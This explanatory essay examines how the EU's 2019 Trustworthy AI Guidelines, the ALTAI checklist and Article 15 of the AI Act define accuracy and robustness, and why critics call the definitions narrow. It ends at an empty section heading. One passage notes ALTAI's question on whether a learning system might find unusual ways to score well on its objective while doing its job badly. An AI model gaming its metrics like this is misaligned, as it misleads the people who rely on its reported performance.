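# Accuracy and robustness in the EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, and the criticism that they define good performance too narrowly

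## What the Guidelines say about accuracy and robustness

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI are voluntary recommendations for people and organisations that develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence in the European Union. An independent group of experts wrote them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. One of their seven requirements for AI systems, "technical robustness and safety", concerns whether a system's output is correct, whether the system keeps working when conditions change or someone attacks it, and whether a repeated test gives the same result.

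Everyday ideas of good technical work are wider than the Guidelines' definition of accuracy. Engineers value a program that runs fast, users value one that helps them, and mathematicians distinguish an elegant proof from one that is merely correct. The definition includes none of these qualities, which is why critics say the Guidelines define good performance too narrowly. How far this criticism holds depends first on the exact wording of the definitions and the rest of the document.

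### Authors and legal status

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018, two months after presenting an AI strategy for Europe. It wanted the group to write ethics guidelines for practitioners, as well as policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and member states. According to slides by one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, for a panel at the European Parliament (2019), 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists members from Airbus, Bosch, Google, IBM and SAP alongside academics from Oxford and Vienna, the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights group Access Now.

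Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group for the Commission. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) reports that the members adopted the text by consensus rather than majority vote, so no camp could impose its view. Any member could decline to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead, but none did. The group met nine times in nine months, and some members complained about the schedule. The consensus covers only the document as a whole; according to a note on its first page, not every member agrees with every statement. The definitions are therefore the result of negotiation under time pressure and should not be read as a technical standard drafted by engineers.

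The Guidelines are not legally binding, because a Commission expert group has no power to make law, and they do not state an official position of the Commission. They are written mainly for "AI practitioners", meaning everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI systems except consumers and other end users. On the day the Guidelines were published, the Commission adopted a Communication, a formal policy statement, that supported their seven requirements and encouraged organisations to apply them. Smuha points out that expert group reports rarely receive such backing. The definitions later appeared in a questionnaire for developers and then in the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI.

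### Components, principles and requirements

The Guidelines move from the abstract to the concrete, starting with the idea of trustworthy AI. According to the European Commission's web page for the text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), such AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The expert group assumes compliance with the law and gives guidance only on the other two components.

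The first chapter starts from the fundamental rights in the EU Charter and arrives at four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how and why a system reached its result. The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements:

1. human agency and oversight (people make their own decisions and supervise the system)
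2. technical robustness and safety (the requirement that contains accuracy)
3. privacy and data governance (developers protect personal data and check its quality)
4. transparency (people can trace and understand how the system reaches its results)
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness (the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities)
6. societal and environmental well-being (developers consider the effects on society and the use of energy)
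7. accountability (auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can seek redress)

A third chapter contains the assessment list, which converts the requirements into questions.

The expert group says that all seven requirements are equally important, so a very accurate system must still fully meet those on fairness and privacy. It also calls the list non-exhaustive, which matters more for the criticism because it leaves room for qualities the group did not list, such as speed or elegance. This is a fair defence against the charge that the group rejected such qualities, but a weaker one against the practical complaint that nothing in the seven headings will prompt developers to look for them.

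### Two meanings of "robust"

The Guidelines use the word "robust" at two levels, with different meanings. As a component of trustworthy AI, robustness has a technical side, which concerns the system itself in the setting and life-cycle stage in which people use it, and a social side, which concerns the context and environment around it. The stated reason for both is that a system can cause harm even when everyone involved means well.

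The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a digital rights non-profit, had argued for this wider view in its comments on the draft. It wrote that researchers who examine automated decisions often find that the underlying problem is in the institution using the AI. Even robust software will not be trustworthy if its job is to carry out the decisions of an untrustworthy system. A benefits office with unjust rules, for example, would still be unjust if it applied them with perfect accuracy.

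The second of the seven requirements uses "robustness" in a narrower sense. Technical robustness means that systems "reliably behave as intended while minimising unintentional and unexpected harm" and prevent unacceptable harm. The definition also covers changes in a system's operating environment and other agents, human or artificial, that may act against the system. The expert group closely links the requirement to the principle of prevention of harm.

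If the purpose of robustness is to prevent harm, then a wrong diagnosis, a hacked controller or an erratic robot is an obvious failure, while a slow but correct program fails only if the delay hurts someone. The social side of robustness means that developers should look for harm more widely, but whether anyone is better off with the system than without it is still a separate question.

### The four parts of technical robustness

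The first of the requirement's four parts is resilience to attack and security. Like other software, AI systems have weaknesses that adversaries can exploit, and the expert group distinguishes attacks by their target. An attacker may corrupt the training data (data poisoning), extract the model or information about it (model leakage), or attack the underlying hardware and software. These attacks may change the system's decisions or cause it to shut down. Developers should also consider unintended uses, including deliberate abuse, and take steps against them.

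Under the heading "fallback plan and general safety", the group calls for safeguards in case something goes wrong. A system might switch from a statistical procedure, whose behaviour comes from patterns in data, to one with fixed rules, or it might stop and ask for a human operator before continuing. The group also says that a system should do what it is supposed to do without harming living beings or the environment. The safety measures needed depend on the size of the risk, which depends on what the system can do.

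Accuracy is the third part. The group defines it as a system's "ability to make correct judgements", for example by sorting information into the proper categories, or to make correct predictions, recommendations or decisions based on data or models. This definition applies to outputs as different as spam filtering, weather forecasts, film suggestions and loan decisions, but correctness is the only quality it mentions.

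The word "correct" does not mean the same thing in each of these cases. An email either is spam or is not, and a forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, but a film recommendation is neither true nor false, and a viewer might be equally happy with any of twenty films. The group offers no test of correctness for such outputs. A correct recommendation could be one that the user finds helpful, which would make usefulness part of the definition after all, but nothing in the text suggests this reading.

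The paragraph on accuracy also covers something besides correctness. When a system cannot avoid occasional errors, the expert group considers it important that the system can indicate how likely they are. To see the difference, suppose two systems each sort 100 letters and put 10 in the wrong pile. Both have a classification accuracy (correct predictions divided by all predictions) of 90%. The first system marks every answer as certain. The second marks 80 answers as certain, all of them right, and 20 as doubtful, of which 10 are wrong. A clerk can find all of the second system's mistakes by rechecking the 20 doubtful letters, but has to recheck all 100 to find the first system's. The second system is therefore better to work with, and the expert group recognises this difference. However, the extra information the second system gives is still about the chance of being incorrect.

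The group also expects more accuracy when the stakes are higher, calling a high level "especially crucial" where a system directly affects human lives. It sets no numerical accuracy threshold for any use.

The last part covers reliability and reproducibility. A reliable system "works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations". Reproducibility describes whether an AI experiment "exhibits the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions". The group says that reliability helps people to scrutinise a system and prevent unintended harm, while reproducibility allows scientists and policymakers to describe accurately what a system does. It also recommends replication files, which let others repeat each step of development from data collection to results.

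Reproducibility alone is weak evidence of quality. A broken scale that shows 70 kilograms for everyone is perfectly reproducible. Reproducibility is valuable because it lets people check other claims. If nobody can reproduce the error rate a developer reports, there is little reason to trust it.

The phrases "behave as intended" and "works properly" in these definitions are loose enough to cover more than correctness. If the designers of an emergency brake specify that it must react within a tenth of a second, a correct reaction after two seconds is not what they intended, and few people would say the brake works properly. On this reading, technical robustness includes speed wherever a specification names it. The reading is reasonable, and it weakens the criticism for systems with hard deadlines. It does not answer the criticism when nobody has specified a time limit and the program is merely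 slower than it needs to be. It is even less of an answer for elegance, since hardly any specification calls for a solution that is illuminating to read.

### Accuracy elsewhere in the text

The Guidelines also discuss accuracy under transparency, where it may conflict with explainability. A simple model whose steps a person can follow may make more mistakes than a complex one that nobody can fully explain. The expert group acknowledges that developers may have to give up some accuracy for explainability, or the reverse, but it does not specify how much.

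The trade-off was disputed during the consultation. The Center for Data Innovation's *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called on the group to drop transparency and explainability as requirements. The Center, a research institute that promotes data-driven innovation and is generally friendly to industry, argued that these requirements would hold algorithms to a standard that people do not meet and would keep some of the most accurate methods out of use. The group kept both. According to Smuha, several commenters had asked what to do when principles or requirements conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs in response. The group also said that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

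As part of transparency, the Guidelines also say that developers should tell practitioners or end users what a system can and cannot do, in a way that suits the use. This could include the system's level of accuracy, though the Guidelines don't require it. The suggestion implies that somebody has measured accuracy as a quantity and can report it, which fits a classifier better than it fits a system that writes essays.

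In the first chapter's discussion of explicability, the Guidelines say that how much explanation people need depends on the context and on how serious the consequences are if the output is wrong. A footnote contrasts inaccurate shopping recommendations, which raise little ethical concern, with a system that evaluates whether a convicted offender should get parole. Most readers will agree with this ranking, but it is based on possible harm. A system whose shopping recommendations are always useless wastes customers' time and earns no one's approval, yet it raises little concern by the footnote's standard.

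### The draft of December 2018

The expert group released a first version of the Guidelines on 18 December 2018. It had received over 500 comments by the time the consultation closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Comparing the first version with the final one shows which parts of the definitions the group reconsidered.

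The draft had two components of trustworthy AI, an "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. Commenters objected that the first mixed up law and ethics, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. Smuha reports that a small legal task force then reviewed the text, and the group split "ethical purpose" into lawful and ethical AI. The draft also had ten requirements, where the final version has seven. It listed them alphabetically to stress that they were equally important, with robustness eighth and safety ninth.

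The AI HLEG's draft already divided robustness into the four parts used in the final text, though in a different order. Safety was a separate, short requirement that the system should do what it is supposed to do without harming users, resources or the environment. The final version moves this duty into the part on the fallback plan. The merger makes sense, because a system can injure the same people whether it goes wrong under attack or by accident. It also places accuracy inside a requirement with "safety" in its name, which strengthens the link between correct output and avoiding harm.

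The draft described accuracy as "an AI's confidence and ability to correctly classify information", followed by much the same list of predictions, recommendations and decisions as in the final version. In machine learning, confidence usually means the probability a system assigns to its own answer. It is odd to count this as part of accuracy, since a system can be very confident and wrong. In the final version, the group deleted the word and added the sentence about indicating the likelihood of errors, which is what a user needs.

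Reproducibility changed more. In the draft, it meant ensuring that results are "consistent across different situations, computational frameworks and input data", which is close to what the final text calls reliability. The draft put both terms under the heading "Reliability & Reproducibility" and did not say how they differed. It did explain that results are hard to reproduce because AI systems are complex, opaque and sensitive to small differences in how developers train them, and because many are non-deterministic, so the same input can lead to different outputs. The final text drops this explanation but makes clear that reliability concerns performance under changing conditions and reproducibility concerns repetition under identical ones.

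Some of the draft's questions for developers were broader than its definitions. The draft asked which definitions of accuracy apply in the system's context and how developers measure and assure each one, so its authors evidently did not think a single measure would suit every case. Under reliability, it asked whether developers have a strategy to test that a product meets its "goals, purposes and intended applications", which is at least a step towards assessing usefulness. The questions on the fallback plan listed three kinds of failure: wrong results, results that society finds unacceptable, and being unavailable. The definition of accuracy cannot capture the last of these, because a system that never answers makes no incorrect judgements.

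At least one commenter raised response time directly. In *Stakeholders' Consultation* (2019), CISPA, a German research centre for information security, said that robustness is part of security and not the other way round. It listed several properties missing from the draft requirement, including protection against tampering with the learning process and "real-time guarantees", assurances that a system will respond within a fixed time. The final text names data poisoning and has "security" in the heading of its first part, but it contains no guarantee about response times. CISPA named real-time guarantees without arguing for them, and it was thinking of security, where a late response can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Its comment supports including speed for systems where that is true, but does not show that speed is a virtue in general.

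The largest change affecting usefulness was to the ethical principles rather than the technical requirements. The draft had five principles, including beneficence, or "do good", which was later dropped. Under this principle, designers should build AI systems to improve individual and collective well-being, for instance by providing common goods and services "at low cost and high quality". Smuha counts its inclusion among the most controversial points in the group, and adds that the members did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. The Center for Democracy & Technology had warned that beliefs about which technologies benefit society differ widely, even among companies. This difficulty is serious because people can usually agree that a misread X-ray is an error, but may disagree for good reasons about whether a new recommendation system does any good.

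The Guidelines address benefit under their sixth requirement, societal and environmental well-being. The European Commission's summary of this requirement lists the aim that AI systems should benefit all human beings, including future generations. The requirement also covers the energy and other resources that a system consumes, so a wasteful program can fall short of it. But these demands concern effects on society and the planet. The technical robustness requirement does not cover whether a tool saves its users time.

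A passage added after the draft comes closest to answering the criticism. Among the technical methods for achieving trustworthy AI, the expert group recommends "quality of service" indicators, which could include the traditional measures of software quality: functionality, performance, usability, reliability, security and maintainability. In software engineering, "performance" normally refers to speed and the use of resources, while usability concerns how easily people can work with a program, and clear, simple code tends to be easier to maintain. The expert group therefore knew of wider criteria for good technical work. However, it put them in a list of optional methods and said the indicators were meant to show whether developers had tested and built a system with security and safety in mind.

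## How the definitions became a checklist and then law

The Guidelines define accuracy and robustness in general terms, and an assessment list sets out what developers should check in a particular system. The expert group presented a pilot version of the list with the Guidelines in April 2019 and a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), in July 2020. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it said that the Act's binding requirements for high-risk categories of system, such as software that selects job applicants, derived from the Guidelines. The meaning of accuracy became narrower in the revised list and wider again in the Commission's instructions for drafting technical standards.

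### The pilot list of 2019

*Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, a page in an online ethics guide, reproduces all seven of the pilot list's questions on accuracy. The broadest is whether developers assessed "what level and definition of accuracy would be required" for the system and its use. Others cover how developers measure and assure accuracy, whether their data is comprehensive and up to date, and whether they need more of it, for instance to eliminate bias. The rest cover the harm that inaccurate predictions would cause, how to tell whether the system makes an unacceptable number of them, and how to increase accuracy.

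The question about the definition of accuracy gives developers more freedom than the Guidelines' definition does. The makers of a film recommender could count a recommendation as accurate if the viewer finishes the film and enjoys it, which would bring usefulness into the assessment. They could also count it as accurate if it predicts the viewer's next click. The list does not help them choose, and its other six questions are about measurement, data and mistakes.

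Under reliability and reproducibility, the expert group kept the draft's question about testing whether a system meets its goals, purposes and intended applications. It also asked whether reproducibility depends on particular conditions, how developers verify reliability, whether they have a process for describing the settings in which the system fails, and whether they tell users how reliable the system is. A developer who takes the question about goals seriously will find out whether the system does its job, not just count its errors. But the developer sets the goals, and a system can meet a goal such as "process 1,000 applications a day" without making anyone better off.

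The fallback questions are more concrete. Developers should say whether the system has a sufficient plan for attacks and other unexpected situations, and estimate the effects of the failures that the draft had listed, including the system being unavailable. They should also define thresholds that trigger the fallback plan, and test the plan. Slowness is most likely to come up here, because a system that takes an hour to answer is in practice unavailable to someone who needs the answer in a minute. To set a threshold, the developer would then have to decide how long is too long. Smaller delays that annoy users without stopping their work would probably never reach that threshold.

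### The pilot and the revision

The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. According to the European Commission, participants could answer an open survey or upload feedback and examples of good practice to the European AI Alliance, an online forum. Some organisations also gave in-depth interviews so that the group could learn about the needs of different sectors. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* gives the number of participants as more than 350. The Commission's account does not include what participants said about the individual questions on accuracy, reliability and fallback, so the group's changes to the wording are the best evidence of what it learned.

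ALTAI has five questions on accuracy instead of seven. The first is whether a low level of accuracy could have critical or damaging consequences, so the developer now begins with the possible harm. The question about data is stricter, because the data should also represent the environment where people will use the system. A new question is whether the system's operation could invalidate the data or assumptions behind it. For example, software that predicts burglaries may lead the police to patrol some streets more often and record more crime there, so the old figures no longer describe the city. Developers should also make sure users know what level of accuracy to expect, an idea that later became a legal duty.

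ALTAI dropped the pilot question about the level and definition of accuracy. Its glossary instead explains accuracy informally as the fraction of predictions a model gets right, which is classification accuracy, though it adds that the choice of metric depends on the task. The change is a loss because the pilot question made developers consider what a correct result would be in their case, while the glossary provides a ready definition that fits an image classifier but not a system that drafts letters.

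Other changes were improvements. The group moved fallback plans from general safety to the heading on reliability and reproducibility, and added a question about how developers handle results with a low confidence score. This question builds on the Guidelines' point that a system should indicate how likely errors are, because a warning is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. The group also asked developers of systems that keep learning during use to consider whether the system might find unusual ways to score well on its objective. Such a system could have excellent figures while doing its job badly, and developers would not discover this by counting errors.

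### Two objections to the list

Some critics doubted that a questionnaire could deal with such matters at all. *From Shortcut to Sleight of Hand*, a critique by a multidisciplinary group, says in its subtitle that the checklist approach "does not work". It calls the need for an objective way to evaluate conformity one of the most debated aspects of the Guidelines.

Answers to the accuracy questions don't show how carefully a company decided what accuracy it needs. Suppose two companies build software that detects fractures in X-rays, and both answer yes when asked whether they assessed the level of accuracy they need. One spent a month with radiologists working out how many missed fractures a hospital could tolerate. The other chose 90% in a short meeting because it sounded high. Both gave the same answer, so a hospital that sees only the answers cannot tell which product to buy.

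The expert group had anticipated part of this objection. It warned in the pilot list that completing the list is not evidence of legal compliance, and that developers need to tailor it to their system's use and context. It also recommended involving both management and operational staff, so that the answers would not come from a single engineer. On this view, the list only has to make people discuss accuracy before releasing a product, and even the company with the short meeting had a discussion it might otherwise have skipped.

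The reply is a convincing defence against the charge of false certification, but it is also a concession that the list cannot determine how much accuracy is enough. If a checklist is meant to remind people of things, an omission is more serious than in a general definition. A developer reading the Guidelines' definition of technical robustness may consider speed as part of "behave as intended", but one working through ALTAI's questions on accuracy will probably answer them without considering anything else.

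The Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data, called the requirements themselves "sound and comprehensive" but objected to the single label "trustworthy AI", because it covers both a system's technical performance and the oversight and accountability around it, which are difficult in different ways. Of the seven requirements, the Foundation placed technical robustness and safety under technical performance, five others under oversight and accountability, and transparency under both.

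The Foundation compared AI with aviation, where people speak of safety and compliance but hardly ever of a "trustworthy plane". Passengers trust a wider system that includes pilot training, design rules and regulators as well as the aircraft. The Foundation feared that a label on an AI tool would work like an organic label on fruit. Officials could point to the label instead of discussing whether the tool suits a particular context or should be used at all.

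In the Guidelines' defence, a good result on one requirement does not make up for a bad result on another. The AI Act also keeps the requirements apart, covering risk management, data, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness in separate articles. It prohibits some uses of AI, which partly answers the worry that nobody would ask whether to use a tool. For all other uses, however, a provider does not have to show that a system is worth having. The Foundation's sorting also makes the gap in the requirements easier to see. If only one of the seven is purely about technical performance, a technical quality that the expert group left out of that requirement has no other obvious place.

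### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The duty falls mainly on providers, the companies or other bodies that develop a system and place it on the market. Providers must declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

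A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Most chatbots, games and office tools are in neither group, so Article 15 does not apply to them. The Guidelines, by contrast, are meant for all AI systems.

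The Act contains no figure for an "appropriate" level. Recital 74, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is normal for EU product law, in which the legislator sets the result and leaves the technical details to standards. The paper also argues that this works less well for AI than for lifts or machinery, because AI models are statistical and the right level depends on which mistakes people are willing to accept. According to the paper, no adopted standards, benchmarks, guidelines or court decisions yet clarify what an "appropriate" level is.

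An example shows what the duty involves in practice. Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency is one of the uses in Annex III. Its provider states the intended purpose, chooses metrics, such as the share of life-threatening calls that the software places in the top category, and tests the software on recorded calls. Annex IV, which sets out the technical documentation, then requires the provider to:

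- name the metrics and explain why they are appropriate for this system
- give the overall level of accuracy it expects for the intended purpose
- give the degree of accuracy for specific groups of people on whom the system will be used
- keep test logs and dated, signed test reports.

In most cases, providers may assess their own compliance, but an outside body must assess some systems. The emergency service must follow the instructions and monitor how the software performs. National authorities supervise the market and may impose fines of up to €15 million for breaches of the high-risk requirements, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues.

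These duties improve on the assessment list because Annex IV requires companies to write down their metrics and defend them. Both makers of X-ray software could answer yes on the list, but the one that chose 90% because it sounded high would have trouble defending that figure. An inspector would still have no official figure to compare with the company's, and could only ask whether its reasons are good. Deciding which metrics are suitable is also difficult, as the case of a melanoma detector shows.

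Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with bodies such as metrology authorities, which are responsible for the accuracy of scales and meters. A duty to "encourage" is weak, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider it uncertain whether anyone is developing such benchmarks. The paragraph is still relevant to the criticism of the Guidelines because it covers "any other relevant performance metrics" as well as accuracy and robustness. These could include response time, so the legislator left room for measuring it without requiring any provider to achieve a particular speed.

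### What carried over from the Guidelines

Recital 27 of the Act refers to the Guidelines and summarises their seven requirements, which it calls non-binding principles. Its summary of technical robustness and safety mentions problems, attacks and unintended harm, but not accuracy. Article 15 does include accuracy, but lists it alongside robustness rather than as part of it. The table compares the main elements.

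| Element | Guidelines (2019) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ability to make correct judgements, predictions, recommendations or decisions | "Appropriate level" for high-risk systems; no definition of the word |
| Likelihood of errors | System should indicate it when occasional errors are unavoidable | Provider declares the general level of accuracy |
| Reliability | Works properly with a range of inputs and situations | Consistent performance through the lifecycle; resilience to errors and faults |
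| Reproducibility | Same behaviour under the same conditions | No counterpart in Article 15 |
| Fallback | Plan for when something goes wrong | Backup or fail-safe plans as one possible means of robustness |
| Attacks | Resilience to attack and security | Separate requirement of cybersecurity |

The treatment of errors has become less demanding in one respect, because Article 15 does not require a system to mark its doubtful answers. Only one of the two letter-sorting systems does so, yet both providers could declare a classification accuracy of 90% and satisfy the duty to state a level. The clerk who has to find the mistakes could not tell from that figure which system is easier to work with. The Act's rules on human oversight may still lead providers to mark doubtful answers, since people need to understand a system's limits to supervise it.

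Reproducibility has no direct equivalent in the Act either. Consistency through the lifecycle is different, because a system could give slightly different answers to the same input every day and still have the same error rate for years. The test logs and signed reports do serve one of the expert group's purposes, which was to let others check a developer's claims. The Act does not define robustness, which makes it harder for engineers to measure. It is also unclear how to declare a level of accuracy for an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision.

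Article 15 of the Act does not mention usefulness or elegance, and neither did the Guidelines' requirement on technical robustness. Article 3 defines an AI system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is a broader idea than correctness. But Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity rather than performance in general, so what it demands of a system depends largely on what "accuracy" means.

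### Accuracy as a metric and as a capability

In early 2022, while the Act was still a proposal, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, listed what it saw as technical errors in the text, including its reliance on accuracy metrics. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, repeated the argument that accuracy is only one of many performance metrics and is often misleading. A system for diagnosing cancer may have high accuracy and still miss many cancers, and patients could die as a result.

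The Commission responded in its standardisation request of 22 May 2023, in which it asked the European standards bodies to write technical standards for the Act. It explained that accuracy means a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed", and that readers should not confuse this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric. Shrishak called the clarification "a step in the right direction" but still considered the word misleading.

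The Commission's definition of accuracy removes the error that the Council had complained about. The final Act supports the definition by requiring providers to explain why their metrics are appropriate, a requirement missing from Annex IV of the 2021 proposal. But the definition is in a request to standards bodies, while providers, buyers and judges will mostly read the Act, which uses "accuracy" without defining it. If a company advertises "99% accuracy", people will understand the word in its everyday sense. Article 15 would have been clearer if it had used "performance", which the Act already defined.

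The Commission's definition also bears on the criticism that the Guidelines are too narrow, because a capability to perform a task can include speed. If the provider of the emergency software designed it to rank a call within five seconds, software that takes ten minutes to produce a perfect ranking lacks the capability to perform that task and is inaccurate in the Commission's sense. The provider cannot easily avoid this by leaving the time limit out of the technical documents, because under the Act a system's intended purpose also depends on the provider's advertising, including a sales brochure that promises answers within five seconds.

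Usefulness fits the definition less easily. Suppose a town buys software that sorts letters from citizens into 40 categories, and it makes no mistakes. If the clerks needed only three categories and now take longer to find letters, the software has made their work harder while still performing the task it was designed for. The provider defines the task, and the definition gives no one a reason to ask whether it was the right one. Elegance would count only if a designer made clarity or insight part of the task, which is conceivable for a program that teaches mathematics but unlikely for most high-risk systems.

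The wider definition therefore answers the criticism about speed where the task has a time limit, and partly answers the one about usefulness where the designers understood what users need. It is broader than the Guidelines' "correct judgements" and much broader than ALTAI's glossary. How much of it reaches developers will depend on the standards.

### From one draft standard to two

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the European Commission's request. Companies may choose not to follow it, but the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a system which complies is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, so the authorities have to prove that it does not. This presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and published a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

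CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. For some time the draft on accuracy and robustness was numbered prEN 18229-2, the second part of an "AI trustworthiness framework". The prefix "prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final. An early description on the Serbian standards body's page, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, included a method for adapting the general requirements to particular fields and applications.

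In February 2026 the draft seemed close to public consultation. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group had dealt with the last requests for changes on 28 and 30 January and planned to send its final version to the Commission around the time of the newsletter's publication. The next step would have been the enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft.

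The committee then reorganised the series. By July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed logging as Part 1, "Transparency" as Part 2 (prEN 18229-2) and human oversight as Part 3, with no part for accuracy or robustness. Both have since returned as separate projects. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, work on Part 4, "Accuracy", and Part 5, "Robustness", began on 4 August 2026.

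The old number can still mislead readers, because another DIN page puts the former title "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary that is entirely about transparency. The draft on accuracy is now prEN 18229-4. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on the website of an EU-funded programme for standards experts, describes the draft as containing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy that are not specific to any sector.

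The Commission's request gives a good reason for the split, since it lists accuracy and robustness as separate areas. The split also partly answers the Open Knowledge Foundation, because the series keeps "trustworthiness" in its name but now treats technical performance and oversight in different documents. It probably delays the work on accuracy and robustness, however. Part 1 went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, as iTeh's *prEN 18229-1* records, more than two months before the official start of the projects on those two areas. The working group had a nearly finished text in February, so it does not have to start from nothing.

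Even a finished standard is unlikely to specify how accurate a system must be. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that general standards cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector. Software that detects offensive posts can acceptably miss a share of cases that would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards describe methods of testing and documentation, and that additional standards for each sector set the thresholds. A standard for clinical use, for instance, could set the minimum share of sick patients that a system must detect.

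Their proposal could also cover speed. They write that the tolerance for "error, delay, or variance" depends on the risks, rules and expectations in each field, so a sector might limit delay as well as error. This is sensible, because half a second matters in a braking system and hardly at all in an overnight check of tax returns. But it makes the result depend on standards for individual sectors, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are doubtful about these too. They expect the standards being developed for particular tasks, such as image recognition and language processing, to give little guidance on which risks and errors are acceptable, which would leave the choice with providers and, in the end, the authorities.

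The Irish Council also criticised who makes such choices. Shrishak doubted that standards bodies have the expertise or the incentive to serve the public interest, since some participants have business models that may conflict with it. The Commission's request says that the public interest should have a prominent role, but Shrishak found it unclear how the Commission would check this. As a safeguard, Commission officials observe the committee's meetings and review each standard before it gains legal effect. But the ETUC newsletter notes that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, which makes it hard for outsiders to follow the drafting. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request for more openness on 27 November 2026.

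### The new dates

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the timetable last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly because of this delay, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

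Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law. Some recent work still uses the earlier timetable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, for example, give August 2027 as the start of fines.

A high-risk system sold before the relevant date generally comes under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider who leaves an older system largely unchanged may therefore never have to justify its accuracy under Article 15. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment also clarifies who benefits from this grace period.

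The accuracy standard may not be ready by December 2027. CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft which passes the enquiry can skip the usual final vote, and the committee then deals with any comments in the next version. Skipping the vote saves months, but the first accuracy standard could be published with known faults.

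By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had been completed, on quality management. Its enquiry opened in late 2025 and drew 1,288 comments, and the draft failed to win enough votes. The standard was published in October 2026, about a year after the enquiry opened. If the accuracy standard takes as long, its enquiry would have to open around the end of 2026 for the standard to appear before the first deadline, and the Commission would still have to review it afterwards.

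If the standard is late, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules for when a full standard is missing. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer rules for using them and firmer deadlines for the standards it requests. Without a standard or a common specification, Article 15 would still apply from the new dates, and each provider would have to make its own case that its system is accurate enough.

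## A melanoma detector: what a single accuracy figure hides

Under Article 15, a company that sells software for detecting skin cancer will have to choose its metrics and justify them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an app that is claimed to detect melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". They point out that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always outputs "no melanoma" could reach a similar score without detecting any cases.

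The app is DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics. It analyses photographs that clinic staff take with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. The paper cites a 2025 Associated Press story, *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate*, whose full headline ends with "in ruling out cancer". Skin Analytics' own announcement, *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, has the same wording and gives 98.9% as the typical figure for dermatologists.

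The words "in ruling out" limit the claim to the moles that DERM cleared, of which 99.8% were presumably free of cancer. Statisticians call this share the negative predictive value, and BriefGlance's *Smartphone AI Earns Top Medical Mark to Fight Skin Cancer* uses that term for the 99.8% figure of a newer version, DERM Zero. The paper's shortened wording is therefore a little unfair to the company, but Skin Analytics chose the word "accuracy", which most people would take to mean the share of all answers that are right.

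### Two programs and 10,000 moles

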